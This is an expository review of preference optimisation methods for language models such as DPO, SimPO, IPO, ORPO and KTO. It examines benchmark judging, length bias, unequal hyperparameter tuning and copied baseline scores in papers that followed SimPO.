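# Baselines and statistical robustness of reported gains in preference optimisation for language models

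## What do these methods do, and how is one said to beat another?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models. For each prompt, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training shifts the model towards responses like those picked. Until 2023 the standard technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, became the usual baseline, the method that researchers compare new ones against. Dozens of variants have appeared since, most with a new loss function (the quantity that training drives down) and a table of scores in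 which the variant outscores DPO.

### One preference pair

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. One response explains the scattering of sunlight in 20 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other takes 30 tokens and gets the physics wrong, so a labeller marks the first as better. In the literature, $x$ denotes the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one.

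Developers normally use such pairs in the third stage of training. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues next-token prediction on example responses, which produces a model that answers questions rather than continuing them. Preference optimisation starts from this SFT model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used a typical open recipe of SFT on UltraChat-200k followed by preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, both public datasets. In a second recipe, they started from ready-made chat models, sampled five new responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as the pair.

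DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective in a few steps. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The best solution has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all:

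$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The change $\Delta(y)$ records how far training has shifted a response's log-probability, and the gap $h$ measures how much further the model has moved towards the better response than towards the worse one. Some invented log-probabilities for the sky example, partway through training, make this concrete:

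| Response | Tokens | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 20 | −24 | −22 | +2 |
| Worse | 30 | −30 | −33 | −3 |

The gap is 2 − (−3) = 5, so with $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. At the start of training both changes were zero, so the loss was 0.69 for any $\beta$. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on the gap. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −26 and −37, the loss would still be 0.47, even though the better response would have become less likely than before training.

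Beta sets how large a gap is needed to lower the loss. For a gap of 5, the loss is 0.67 at $\beta$ = 0.01 and 0.007 at $\beta$ = 1. The pair's weight in the next update shrinks along with the loss. Apart from a constant factor, it is 0.49 at $\beta$ = 0.01 and 0.007 at $\beta$ = 1. A low beta therefore lets the model move far from the reference model before a pair's weight becomes small, while a high beta keeps the model close. Meng and colleagues confirmed that raising beta reduced this drift. In one of their set-ups a smaller beta also gave better benchmark scores, and they suspect that staying near a weak reference model has little value.

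### What the variants change

The IPO method grew out of an objection to this account of beta. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that a dataset with few verdicts per comparison can make the better response look certain to win. DPO's loss then has no minimum at any finite gap. It keeps falling as $h$ grows, and its optimum gives the worse response a probability of zero at every setting of beta. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance from a fixed target:

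$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter $\tau$ plays the same role as beta. At $\tau$ = 0.1 the target is 5, which the sky pair has just reached, so its loss is zero. Widening the gap to 8 would raise the loss to 9. The drawback is that every pair gets the same target. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this produces a stronger training signal from pairs of nearly equal quality and a weaker one from pairs with an obvious winner. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of possible actions and left language models to future work.

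SimPO removes the reference model. Meng and colleagues score a response by its average log-probability per token, and demand that the better response lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

where $a(y)$ is the average log-probability and $|y|$ the length in tokens. Their argument is that average log-probability roughly governs what a model writes, whereas DPO optimises something else. Among the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own score, almost half had the average log-probabilities in the wrong order. The sky pair illustrates the mismatch. Both responses average −1.1 per token (−22/20 and −33/30), so SimPO registers a tie where DPO registers progress. With $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1 the SimPO loss is 1.31, and the averages would have to differ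 by 0.5 per token just to meet the margin.

The example also shows why beta values do not transfer between DPO and SimPO. Meng and colleagues searched 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, because SimPO's beta multiplies a per-token average and DPO's multiplies a sum over all tokens. SimPO's margin must also be tuned, and it can matter a good deal. On a Mistral 7B model trained with the open recipe, SimPO scored 21.5% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 (described below), 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without length normalisation, against 15.1% for DPO. Removing the margin therefore eliminated most of SimPO's lead in that set-up. On the ready-made Mistral chat model, removing it lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

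Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged SFT and preference optimisation into a single stage. They had observed that SFT on the better responses alone also raises the probability of the worse ones, and they argued that a mild penalty is enough to correct this. With $p(y)$ for the exponential of the average log-probability and odds$(y) = p(y)/(1-p(y))$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

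The first term is ordinary SFT and the second contrasts the two responses. For the sky pair the odds are equal, so at $\lambda$ = 0.1 the SFT term contributes 1.10 and the contrast term 0.07. The original ORPO has no beta. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added one inside the contrast term so that they could tune ORPO in the same way as the other methods, and moved SFT back into a separate stage. They also warn that some code libraries call $\lambda$ "beta", which makes it easy to misconfigure a baseline.

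KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. It pushes each response's log-ratio to the reference model above an estimate of the model's overall drift if the response is desirable, and below it if undesirable.

| Method | Reference model | Length normalisation | Margin or target | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | None | Separate stage |
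| IPO | Yes | No | Fixed target gap | Separate stage |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Margin $\gamma$ | Separate stage |
| ORPO | No | Yes | None | Merged into the loss |
| KTO | Yes | No | None, but a shared reference point | Usually a separate stage |

### How a judge turns responses into a score

Because a low loss does not establish that a model writes good responses, most papers use chat benchmarks in which a strong language model acts as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argued for this practice, reporting that GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. It also reported that GPT-4, when shown two similar answers in both orders, gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. When the researchers padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they contained,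 GPT-4 rated the padded version higher in 8.7% of cases, and two other judges each did so in 91.3%.

Three benchmarks dominate the DPO literature. The details below are those that Meng and colleagues used:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Fixed comparison model | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (version 0314) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
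| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer the same 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. When a paper reports that method A beats DPO, the judge usually hasn't compared A's answers directly with DPO's. The lead is the difference between their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so a lead of 5 points does not mean that the judge would pick A over DPO 55% of the time.

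Raw win rates reward long answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the same GPT-4 model to be detailed rather than concise, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts as the sum of three terms: the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the prompt. The length term levels off for large differences. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average win probability. For example, if the model and difficulty terms sum to −0.4 on some prompt and the length term adds 0.6 (invented numbers), the fitted probability of a win is σ(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

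The length-controlled win rate is therefore a model's estimate of what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. Length control narrowed the range of win rates in the verbosity test to between 41.9% and 51.6%, so the correction is large but incomplete. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That correlation was measured across 38 commercial and open models, whose abilities differ far more than those of two fine-tuned copies of the same model. It is therefore limited evidence that the win rate is reliable for the small gaps between DPO and its variants.

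Which method ranks higher can depend on whether win rates are corrected for response length. On Mistral's ready-made chat model, Meng and colleagues found that CPO, another variant without a reference model, led DPO by 28.8% to 24.9% on raw win rate but trailed it by 23.8% to 26.8% after they controlled for length.

CPO also led on Arena-Hard, where these experiments applied no length correction. Arena-Hard draws on user prompts from Chatbot Arena. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it as a hard subset of 500 prompts, with a GPT-4 judge comparing each answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports that it agrees with Chatbot Arena's rankings 98.6% of the time and costs about 20 dollars per evaluation.

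MT-Bench, the oldest of the three, has ten questions, each with a follow-up request, in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In the usual set-up the judge grades one conversation at a time. The resulting scores separate methods poorly. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the Llama 3 chat model, used as the SFT model, and nine preference-optimised versions of it all scored between 6.7 and 7.0, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%.

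### What a five-point lead takes for granted

Papers can report a difference between two win rates in percentage points or as a relative gain. On the Mistral model trained with the open recipe, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% against DPO's 15.1%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms. On the Llama 3 chat model, SimPO scored 44.7% against DPO's 40.3%, a gain of 4.4 points, or only 11%. A low starting score makes the relative gain look dramatic. Five points correspond to about 40 of the 805 prompts on AlpacaEval 2 and 25 of the 500 on Arena-Hard.

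Crediting those prompts to a new loss function assumes that DPO had an equally good chance to do well. Giving every method the same settings does not ensure this. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate (the size of each update) is usually two to ten times DPO's, and that DPO's best beta need not suit KTO. Two studies comparing DPO with ORPO reached opposite results. Hong and colleagues, training the small model Phi-2, measured 6.35% for ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.78% for SFT followed by DPO. With Llama 2, their DPO model produced output that they could not evaluate, and a run that fails outright is weak evidence about DPO. Meng and colleagues later tuned each method separately and started both from the same SFT model, and DPO beat ORPO in all four of their set-ups, by between 0.4 and 11.8 points. The two studies used different models and different starting points for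 ORPO, so tuning may not account for the whole reversal.

The lead must also be larger than chance would produce. The same trained model scores differently with other prompts, another sample of its responses or another judge, which is called evaluation noise. Repeating the training with a new random seed produces a different model, which adds training-seed noise. One of Hong and colleagues' ORPO models scored 0.34 points higher than Zephyr-β, a well-known DPO model, but the reported error on each score was almost a full point.

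Which method comes out ahead also depends on which scores are compared. In the open-recipe Mistral experiments, KTO trailed DPO by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 but led it by almost 17 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Averaging the two would put KTO more than 7 points ahead, while DPO would win if only chat benchmarks were used.

Finally, both methods need the same training budget: the same data, number of updates, generated responses and computing time. Meng and colleagues held the number of passes over the data and the batch size constant across methods, though SimPO still ran about 20% faster than a plain DPO implementation because it does not use a reference model. But their headline score of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 came from a Gemma 2 model whose training pairs they had ranked with a stronger reward model. They report that this change improves results significantly, so the 21-point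 rise over the original Gemma chat model reflects better data as well as the SimPO loss. Budgets are even harder to match in comparisons with online methods such as PPO and GRPO, which generate new responses throughout training.

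## Which baselines do papers compare against?

The SimPO experiments that Meng and colleagues ran in 2024 became a template for later papers on DPO variants. They used two recipes, an open one called Base and one called Instruct that uses ready-made chat models. They applied both to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which gave four set-ups, all with prompts from UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues encouraged other researchers to adopt these settings for fairer comparisons, and released the trained models and the preference data.

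### SimPO's rivals and its headline gains

SimPO compares its method with eight others, and its tables also list the SFT model from which each run started. The eight are DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, R-DPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. R-DPO adds a term to DPO's loss to stop the model from exploiting length. RRHF and SLiC-HF, both from 2023, are ranking losses that combine a contrast between the two responses with ordinary SFT on the better one.

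The headline gains over DPO are up to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Each is the largest of four differences, and the two come from different set-ups. The gains also look different against the strongest rival in each set-up, named here in brackets:

| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2: lead over DPO | AlpacaEval 2: lead over best rival | Arena-Hard: lead over DPO | Arena-Hard: lead over best rival |
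|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 4.1 (R-DPO) | 6.2 | 6.2 (DPO) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 4.8 (R-DPO) | 4.7 | −1.6 (CPO) |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 3.8 (DPO) | 7.5 | 5.6 (IPO) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 3.6 (R-DPO) | 1.2 | 0.7 (R-DPO) |

On AlpacaEval 2, DPO was a strong baseline. Of SimPO's seven other baselines, only R-DPO beat it in any set-up, by at most 2.3 points, and Meng and colleagues concluded that many variants have no advantage over plain DPO. DPO was much easier to beat on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, where five of the seven outscored it and ORPO came within 0.2 points of SimPO. CPO scored highest there, but its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that the benchmark rewards longer answers.

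They took some care to be fair to the baselines. They tuned every method separately, and they chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base based on DPO's results and used it for all methods, which should favour DPO if anything. The comparison was less fair to KTO, which they trained with a different optimiser from the one in the original KTO runs.

A baseline's score also depends on its training data. In a follow-up experiment, a stronger reward model ranked the Llama-3-Instruct pairs, and DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. That 7.9-point rise is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO on this benchmark in any of the four set-ups. SimPO rose too, to 53.7%, but its raw win rate only tied with DPO's at 47.5%, and IPO scored slightly higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard. A fair test of a new method trained on better-ranked pairs therefore requires rerunning DPO on the same pairs.

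### Four papers that followed

Four papers that appeared between June 2025 and June 2026 illustrate how later researchers treated the template when picking baselines. Each was chosen because it proposes a new loss and reuses SimPO's set-ups or preference data. The group is too small and closely related to show how common each practice is.

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies SimPO's loss only to tokens with below-average probability under the model, on the theory that predictable tokens carry little information about preference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyPO, which works like DPO but treats the reference model as neutral on any pair where that model assigns the worse response a higher probability. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces SimPO's beta and margin with one target computed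 from the data before training. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) presents DPOP, which adds a penalty on the reference model's own answer for as long as the model in training assigns the worse response a higher probability.

| Paper | Baselines | Origin of baseline scores | Tuning of baselines | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues (ConfPO) | SFT, SimPO's eight rivals and SimPO | SimPO retrained; public models for the rest, with Arena-Hard scores apparently carried over | None; SimPO at its published settings | Not stated |
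| Yuan and colleagues (HyPO) | DPO, SLiC-HF, CPO, KTO, SimPO, FocalPO, TR-DPO, RainbowPO | Rerun | Small search for each method | Not stated in the main text |
| Fan and colleagues (ξ-DPO) | SFT, DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO, SimPO, AlphaDPO | MT-Bench apparently carried over; origin of the other baseline models not stated | Search ranges listed | Not stated |
| Sun (DPOP) | DPO, SimPO, AlphaDPO | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

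The long lists of baselines overlap heavily with SimPO's, so the number of baselines is a poor guide to how hard they are to beat. Yuan and colleagues updated their list the most, adding three recent DPO variants, and ran the baselines themselves. But they left out R-DPO, the only baseline that beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the SimPO experiments.

Copying a DPO score from an earlier paper is risky because the score changes from paper to paper, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

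| Paper | Mistral-Instruct: start | Mistral-Instruct: DPO | Llama-3-Instruct: start | Llama-3-Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 17.1 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 40.3 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 24.4 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | – | 35.1 | – | 40.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | 19.0 | 20.3 | 24.0 | 40.2 |
| Sun | – | – | – | 41.8 |

The starting models are fixed public downloads, so the differences in their scores come from evaluation alone. Yoon and colleagues also evaluated the DPO models that Meng and colleagues had released, using a different judge configuration, and the Mistral model's score rose from 26.8% to 36.1%. A paper that scored a new method with the second configuration but copied the DPO score from the first would overstate the method's gain by about nine points.

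In the ξ-DPO paper, DPO improved the Mistral chat model by only 1.3 points, compared with 9.7 in the original experiments and 11.7 in Yoon and colleagues' re-evaluation. Evaluation does not explain DPO's low score in the ξ-DPO paper, so much of ξ-DPO's 12.9-point lead over DPO in that set-up comes from an unusually weak DPO baseline. Its leads of 3.0 points over SimPO and 0.9 points over AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adaptive margin, are more informative.

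### A case of carried-over scores

ConfPO's Arena-Hard table appears to reuse baseline scores from the SimPO paper. Yoon and colleagues state that they retrained SimPO and used Meng and colleagues' public models for the other baselines. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores for those models are new, but all 36 Arena-Hard scores (SFT and eight methods in four set-ups) are identical to those in SimPO's main results table. The response lengths and confidence intervals also match those in a more detailed table in the SimPO paper's appendix.

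The ConfPO paper evidently copied baseline figures from SimPO. The copying is visible because SimPO's two tables disagree. For RRHF on Mistral-Base, SimPO's main table gives 5.8%, while its appendix gives 6.9% with an interval of 6.0% to 8.0%. ConfPO pairs the 5.8% with the appendix's interval, so the score lies outside it. Four other baseline scores in ConfPO also lie outside their intervals. Yoon and colleagues do not say that they copied these figures, but a fresh evaluation would hardly reproduce 36 of SimPO's scores to the decimal, and it would not put a score outside its own interval.

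The ConfPO rows have a similar fault. They show the same interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, and the same average length, 699 tokens, in all four set-ups, although the scores range from 16.9% to 32.8%. The interval and length match those of the original SimPO model on Mistral-Base, so they are probably left over from a copied row.

Such slips would matter little if they affected only RRHF. But the mixture of old and new scores also affects ConfPO's comparison with SimPO, the method that it modifies. The retrained SimPO did worse on Arena-Hard than the published one in three of four set-ups:

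| Set-up | ConfPO | SimPO, retrained | SimPO, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 16.9 | 13.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 22.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 23.8 | 21.1 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 32.8 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

ConfPO beats the retrained SimPO models by almost 2 points on average, but it beats the published scores by 0.3 points and loses to them in one set-up. Retraining is the better practice because both methods then run on the same code and hardware. Still, ConfPO's lead over the retrained models is only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.6 points between the published and retrained SimPO models, which used the same settings. The AlpacaEval 2 results, where Yoon and colleagues scored every model afresh, are better evidence for ConfPO, which leads SimPO there by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

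Copying baseline scores can also repeat old mistakes. For the Llama-3-Base set-up, SimPO's main and appendix tables contain the same three pairs of AlpacaEval 2 scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, but assign them to different methods. CPO's length-controlled win rate is 10.8% in the main table and 12.3% in the appendix. All three methods are far below DPO's 18.2% in both tables, so the mix-up doesn't affect SimPO's headline gains, but it would matter to someone who copied CPO's score from the paper.

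The ξ-DPO paper probably also reuses scores, in this case from the SimPO paper. Its MT-Bench ratings for SFT and seven methods in three set-ups match the SimPO paper's in all 24 cases, and its cells for AlphaDPO, which the SimPO paper did not test, are empty. MT-Bench ratings cluster so tightly that a few matches could easily be chance, but 24 out of 24 is unlikely to be.

### Baselines that are missing

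A baseline can be missing even from a list of nine methods. The most useful addition is often DPO with one feature of the new method, because it shows which part of the method produced the gain. After SimPO's release, researchers asked whether its length normalisation would help DPO too. Meng and colleagues tested this by dividing each response's change in log-probability by its length:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

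For the sky pair, the gap of 5 becomes 2/20 + 3/30, or 0.2 per token. On Mistral-Base, length normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, half a point below SimPO, so it accounts for nearly all of SimPO's 6.4-point headline gain. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached 32.1%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because length and preference were closely linked in the Mistral-Base pairs, while the winning and losing responses in the Mistral-Instruct pairs had similar lengths. The strength of length-normalised DPO as a baseline therefore depends on the dataset. None of the four later papers lists it as a baseline in its main comparison.

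HyPO's comparison with DPO lacks a similar control. For HyPO, Yuan and colleagues used a reference model already trained with SimPO and required the better response to win by a fixed margin, but plain DPO had neither advantage. HyPO leads DPO by an average of 8.9 points over four AlpacaEval 2 scores on Llama 3. Without the two additions the lead is 4.7 points, so they account for almost half of it. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that a stronger reference model helps DPO, so the comparison should also have included DPO with the SimPO-trained reference. A separate test gives cleaner support for their central idea because both methods used the same starting model, pipeline and settings. In that test, the judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

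These tables also usually lack a baseline fine-tuned only on the preferred responses. Their SFT row normally shows the starting model, before training on the preference data. The missing baseline could separate the benefit of comparing two responses from the benefit of training on good ones. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with database queries, the preferred responses contained the correct queries with worked reasoning, and another model produced the worse ones. Training with ξ-DPO raised accuracy from 51.0% to 69.0%, and SimPO reached 68.7%. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the 18-point gain required comparisons.

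Indirect evidence suggests that imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a weaker baseline on chat benchmarks. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO's loss in the set-up with better-ranked pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The same change raised accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1%, so the strength of the missing SFT baseline may depend on the benchmark.

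None of the five papers includes online methods in its main comparisons. Meng and colleagues pointed to existing studies of DPO and PPO and left a comparison of PPO with SimPO to future work. Yuan and colleagues excluded methods that train on fresh responses because HyPO works with fixed pairs. Excluding online methods is reasonable if the question is which loss makes the best use of a fixed dataset, but it leaves open whether a developer with the same computing budget should use a fixed dataset at all.

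### What a random choice can reveal

For a method that selects part of the data, the simplest baseline is to select the same amount at random, which needs no tuning. Yoon and colleagues included this control for ConfPO. Mistral-Base scored 23.3% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on randomly chosen tokens, compared with 27.1% for SimPO on all tokens and 28.9% for ConfPO. Using fewer tokens lowered the score in itself, so ConfPO's gain must come from which tokens it keeps.

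The random baseline did far better for choosing preference pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses and a reward model or another language model labels pairs of them. Because labels cost money, researchers have proposed active selection, which labels only the pairs expected to teach the model the most. Oh and colleagues tested a version that picks the prompts on which the model is least certain and then, among those, the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. They compared it with random selection at the same labelling budget, using three training seeds.

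Their starting models had already undergone SFT on the preferred responses, which filled the gap described above. The win rates measure improvement over those models. With GPT-5-mini as judge on a harmlessness task, active selection brought Llama 3.2 3B to a win rate of 78.5%, below the 85.5% reached with random selection. If the starting model had been the only baseline, the 78.5% would have looked like a success for active selection. The difference was larger for Qwen3 1.7B, which reached 66.4% with active selection and 85.1% with random selection.

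Across all 12 combinations of three models and four judges on the harmlessness task, active and random selection each had the higher average win rate six times. Active selection took about 20 times as long per training cycle, 181 seconds against 9. These results are good evidence against a consistent advantage for active selection, but they do not show that it is useless. In three combinations it led by 18 to 23 points, because some of the random runs collapsed. With Gemma 2B and a safety-focused reward model, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The random runs varied widely between seeds, so three seeds are too few to estimate reliably how often such collapses happen.

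Win rates from a reward model can also be misleading in this situation. During training, one Gemma 2B model's answers shrank until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its measured win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues caught such failures because they also measured general abilities. Their study tested only one selection strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so other strategies may still beat random choice.

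### Why the lists stay short

Researchers give several reasons for leaving methods out. One is limited resources, which Oh and colleagues cite as their reason for testing only one selection strategy. Each additional baseline needs its own training runs, preferably several for tuning, and then paid calls to a judge.

Researchers also choose baselines that make their results comparable with earlier tables. Yoon and colleagues chose baselines similar to those in the SimPO paper, and Yuan and colleagues say they followed established settings to make their comparison fair. A shared set-up makes papers easier to compare, but it also encourages researchers to keep the same baselines and sometimes, as with ConfPO, the same numbers.

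Sun gives the most direct explanation for a short list of baselines. The paper compares DPOP only with DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO because several other DPO variants brought no consistent gain over SimPO in that experimental setting and were often more sensitive to tuning. Dropping methods that failed in preliminary runs is sensible when computing time is scarce, but the paper gives no scores for the discarded variants, so readers cannot check whether they were weak or badly tuned.

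That distinction can change a ranking. On Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues found KTO 7.2 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which would justify leaving it out of later comparisons. When Yuan and colleagues retrained both methods with their own small search, KTO trailed by only 0.4 points.

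## How much of a gain can unequal tuning produce?

Every method in these comparisons has hyperparameters, settings such as beta and the learning rate that are fixed before training. Researchers usually try several settings and report the best result. The number and range of settings tried make up a method's tuning budget. A larger budget raises the best score by luck alone, because each extra run is another chance at a high score. If the range leaves out the values at which a method works, the method will look weak however many runs it gets. In the SimPO experiments, luck adds roughly half a point, whereas a badly chosen setting can lower a method's score by ten points or more.

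### What extra runs are worth

Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for every method and combined them with values specific to each loss. If they ran every combination, which they do not state, the budgets were as follows:

| Method | Loss-specific values | Settings | Expected best of that many (standard deviations above the mean) | AlpacaEval 2 score, Mistral-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
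| DPO | 3 betas | 12 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| KTO | 3 betas | 12 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| CPO | 3 betas | 12 | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| IPO | 4 targets | 16 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 4 weights | 16 | 1.8 | 14.7 |
| RRHF | 4 weights | 16 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| R-DPO | 3 betas × 4 length penalties | 48 | 2.2 | 17.4 |
| SimPO | 2 betas × 6 margins | 48 | 2.2 | 21.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 margins × 4 weights | 64 | 2.3 | 10.9 |

The fourth column assumes that all of a method's settings are equally good and that their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The best of 12 scores is then on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 48 is 2.2 above it. SimPO's larger grid therefore raises its expected best score by about 0.6 standard deviations. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates. With a standard deviation of one point, SimPO would gain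 about 0.6 points over DPO by luck. Its actual lead on Mistral-Base was 6.4 points, which the extra runs could explain only if the standard deviation exceeded 10 points.

The estimate is rough. All settings answer the same 805 prompts, so an easy set of prompts raises every score and gives the larger grid no advantage. Training-seed noise, however, does favour the larger grid. But the table suggests that the number of runs did not decide the ranking, because R-DPO had as many settings as SimPO and scored 4.1 points lower, and SLiC-HF had the most settings and scored below DPO.

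Luck matters more when researchers tune their own method and run the baseline only once. The best of 48 settings is expected to beat a single setting by 2.2 standard deviations, which is enough to produce many of the one- and two-point gains in this literature.

### When the search misses the good values

Meng and colleagues searched DPO betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, searched seven values from 0.005 to 1.0. They first compared betas at one learning rate, then took the two best and tried four more learning rates with each. This comes to 15 runs for DPO. SimPO got 20, with the betas and margins from the original SimPO grid, so neither method had much of an advantage from luck. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

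| Set-up | Best DPO beta | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Base | 0.005 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Instruct | 0.05 | 36.3 | 33.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Base | 0.005 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Instruct | 0.01 | 52.2 | 51.7 | −0.5 |

Extending the range of beta mattered only at the lower end. No best beta exceeded 0.05, and in both Base set-ups the best value was half the lowest one in the SimPO paper. Pan and colleagues tried nothing lower than this best value, so DPO might do better still at a smaller beta.

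Retuned DPO overtook SimPO on both ready-made chat models, but SimPO kept a large lead on the Qwen base model. Pan and colleagues suggest that response lengths explain the difference. The shorter response in a pair was on average 47% shorter than the longer one in the Base data, but only 22% to 30% shorter in the Instruct data, where SimPO's length normalisation therefore had less to correct. We cannot tell from these results how many points DPO gained from the wider tuning range, because the models differ from those in the SimPO paper, as does the reward model that ranked the Instruct pairs.

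SimPO's search range may also have been too narrow. Its best beta was 2.5 in all four set-ups, the higher of the only two values tested. When Meng and colleagues retrained SimPO on better-ranked pairs, they used a beta of 10 and a margin of 3, both far outside their published grid.

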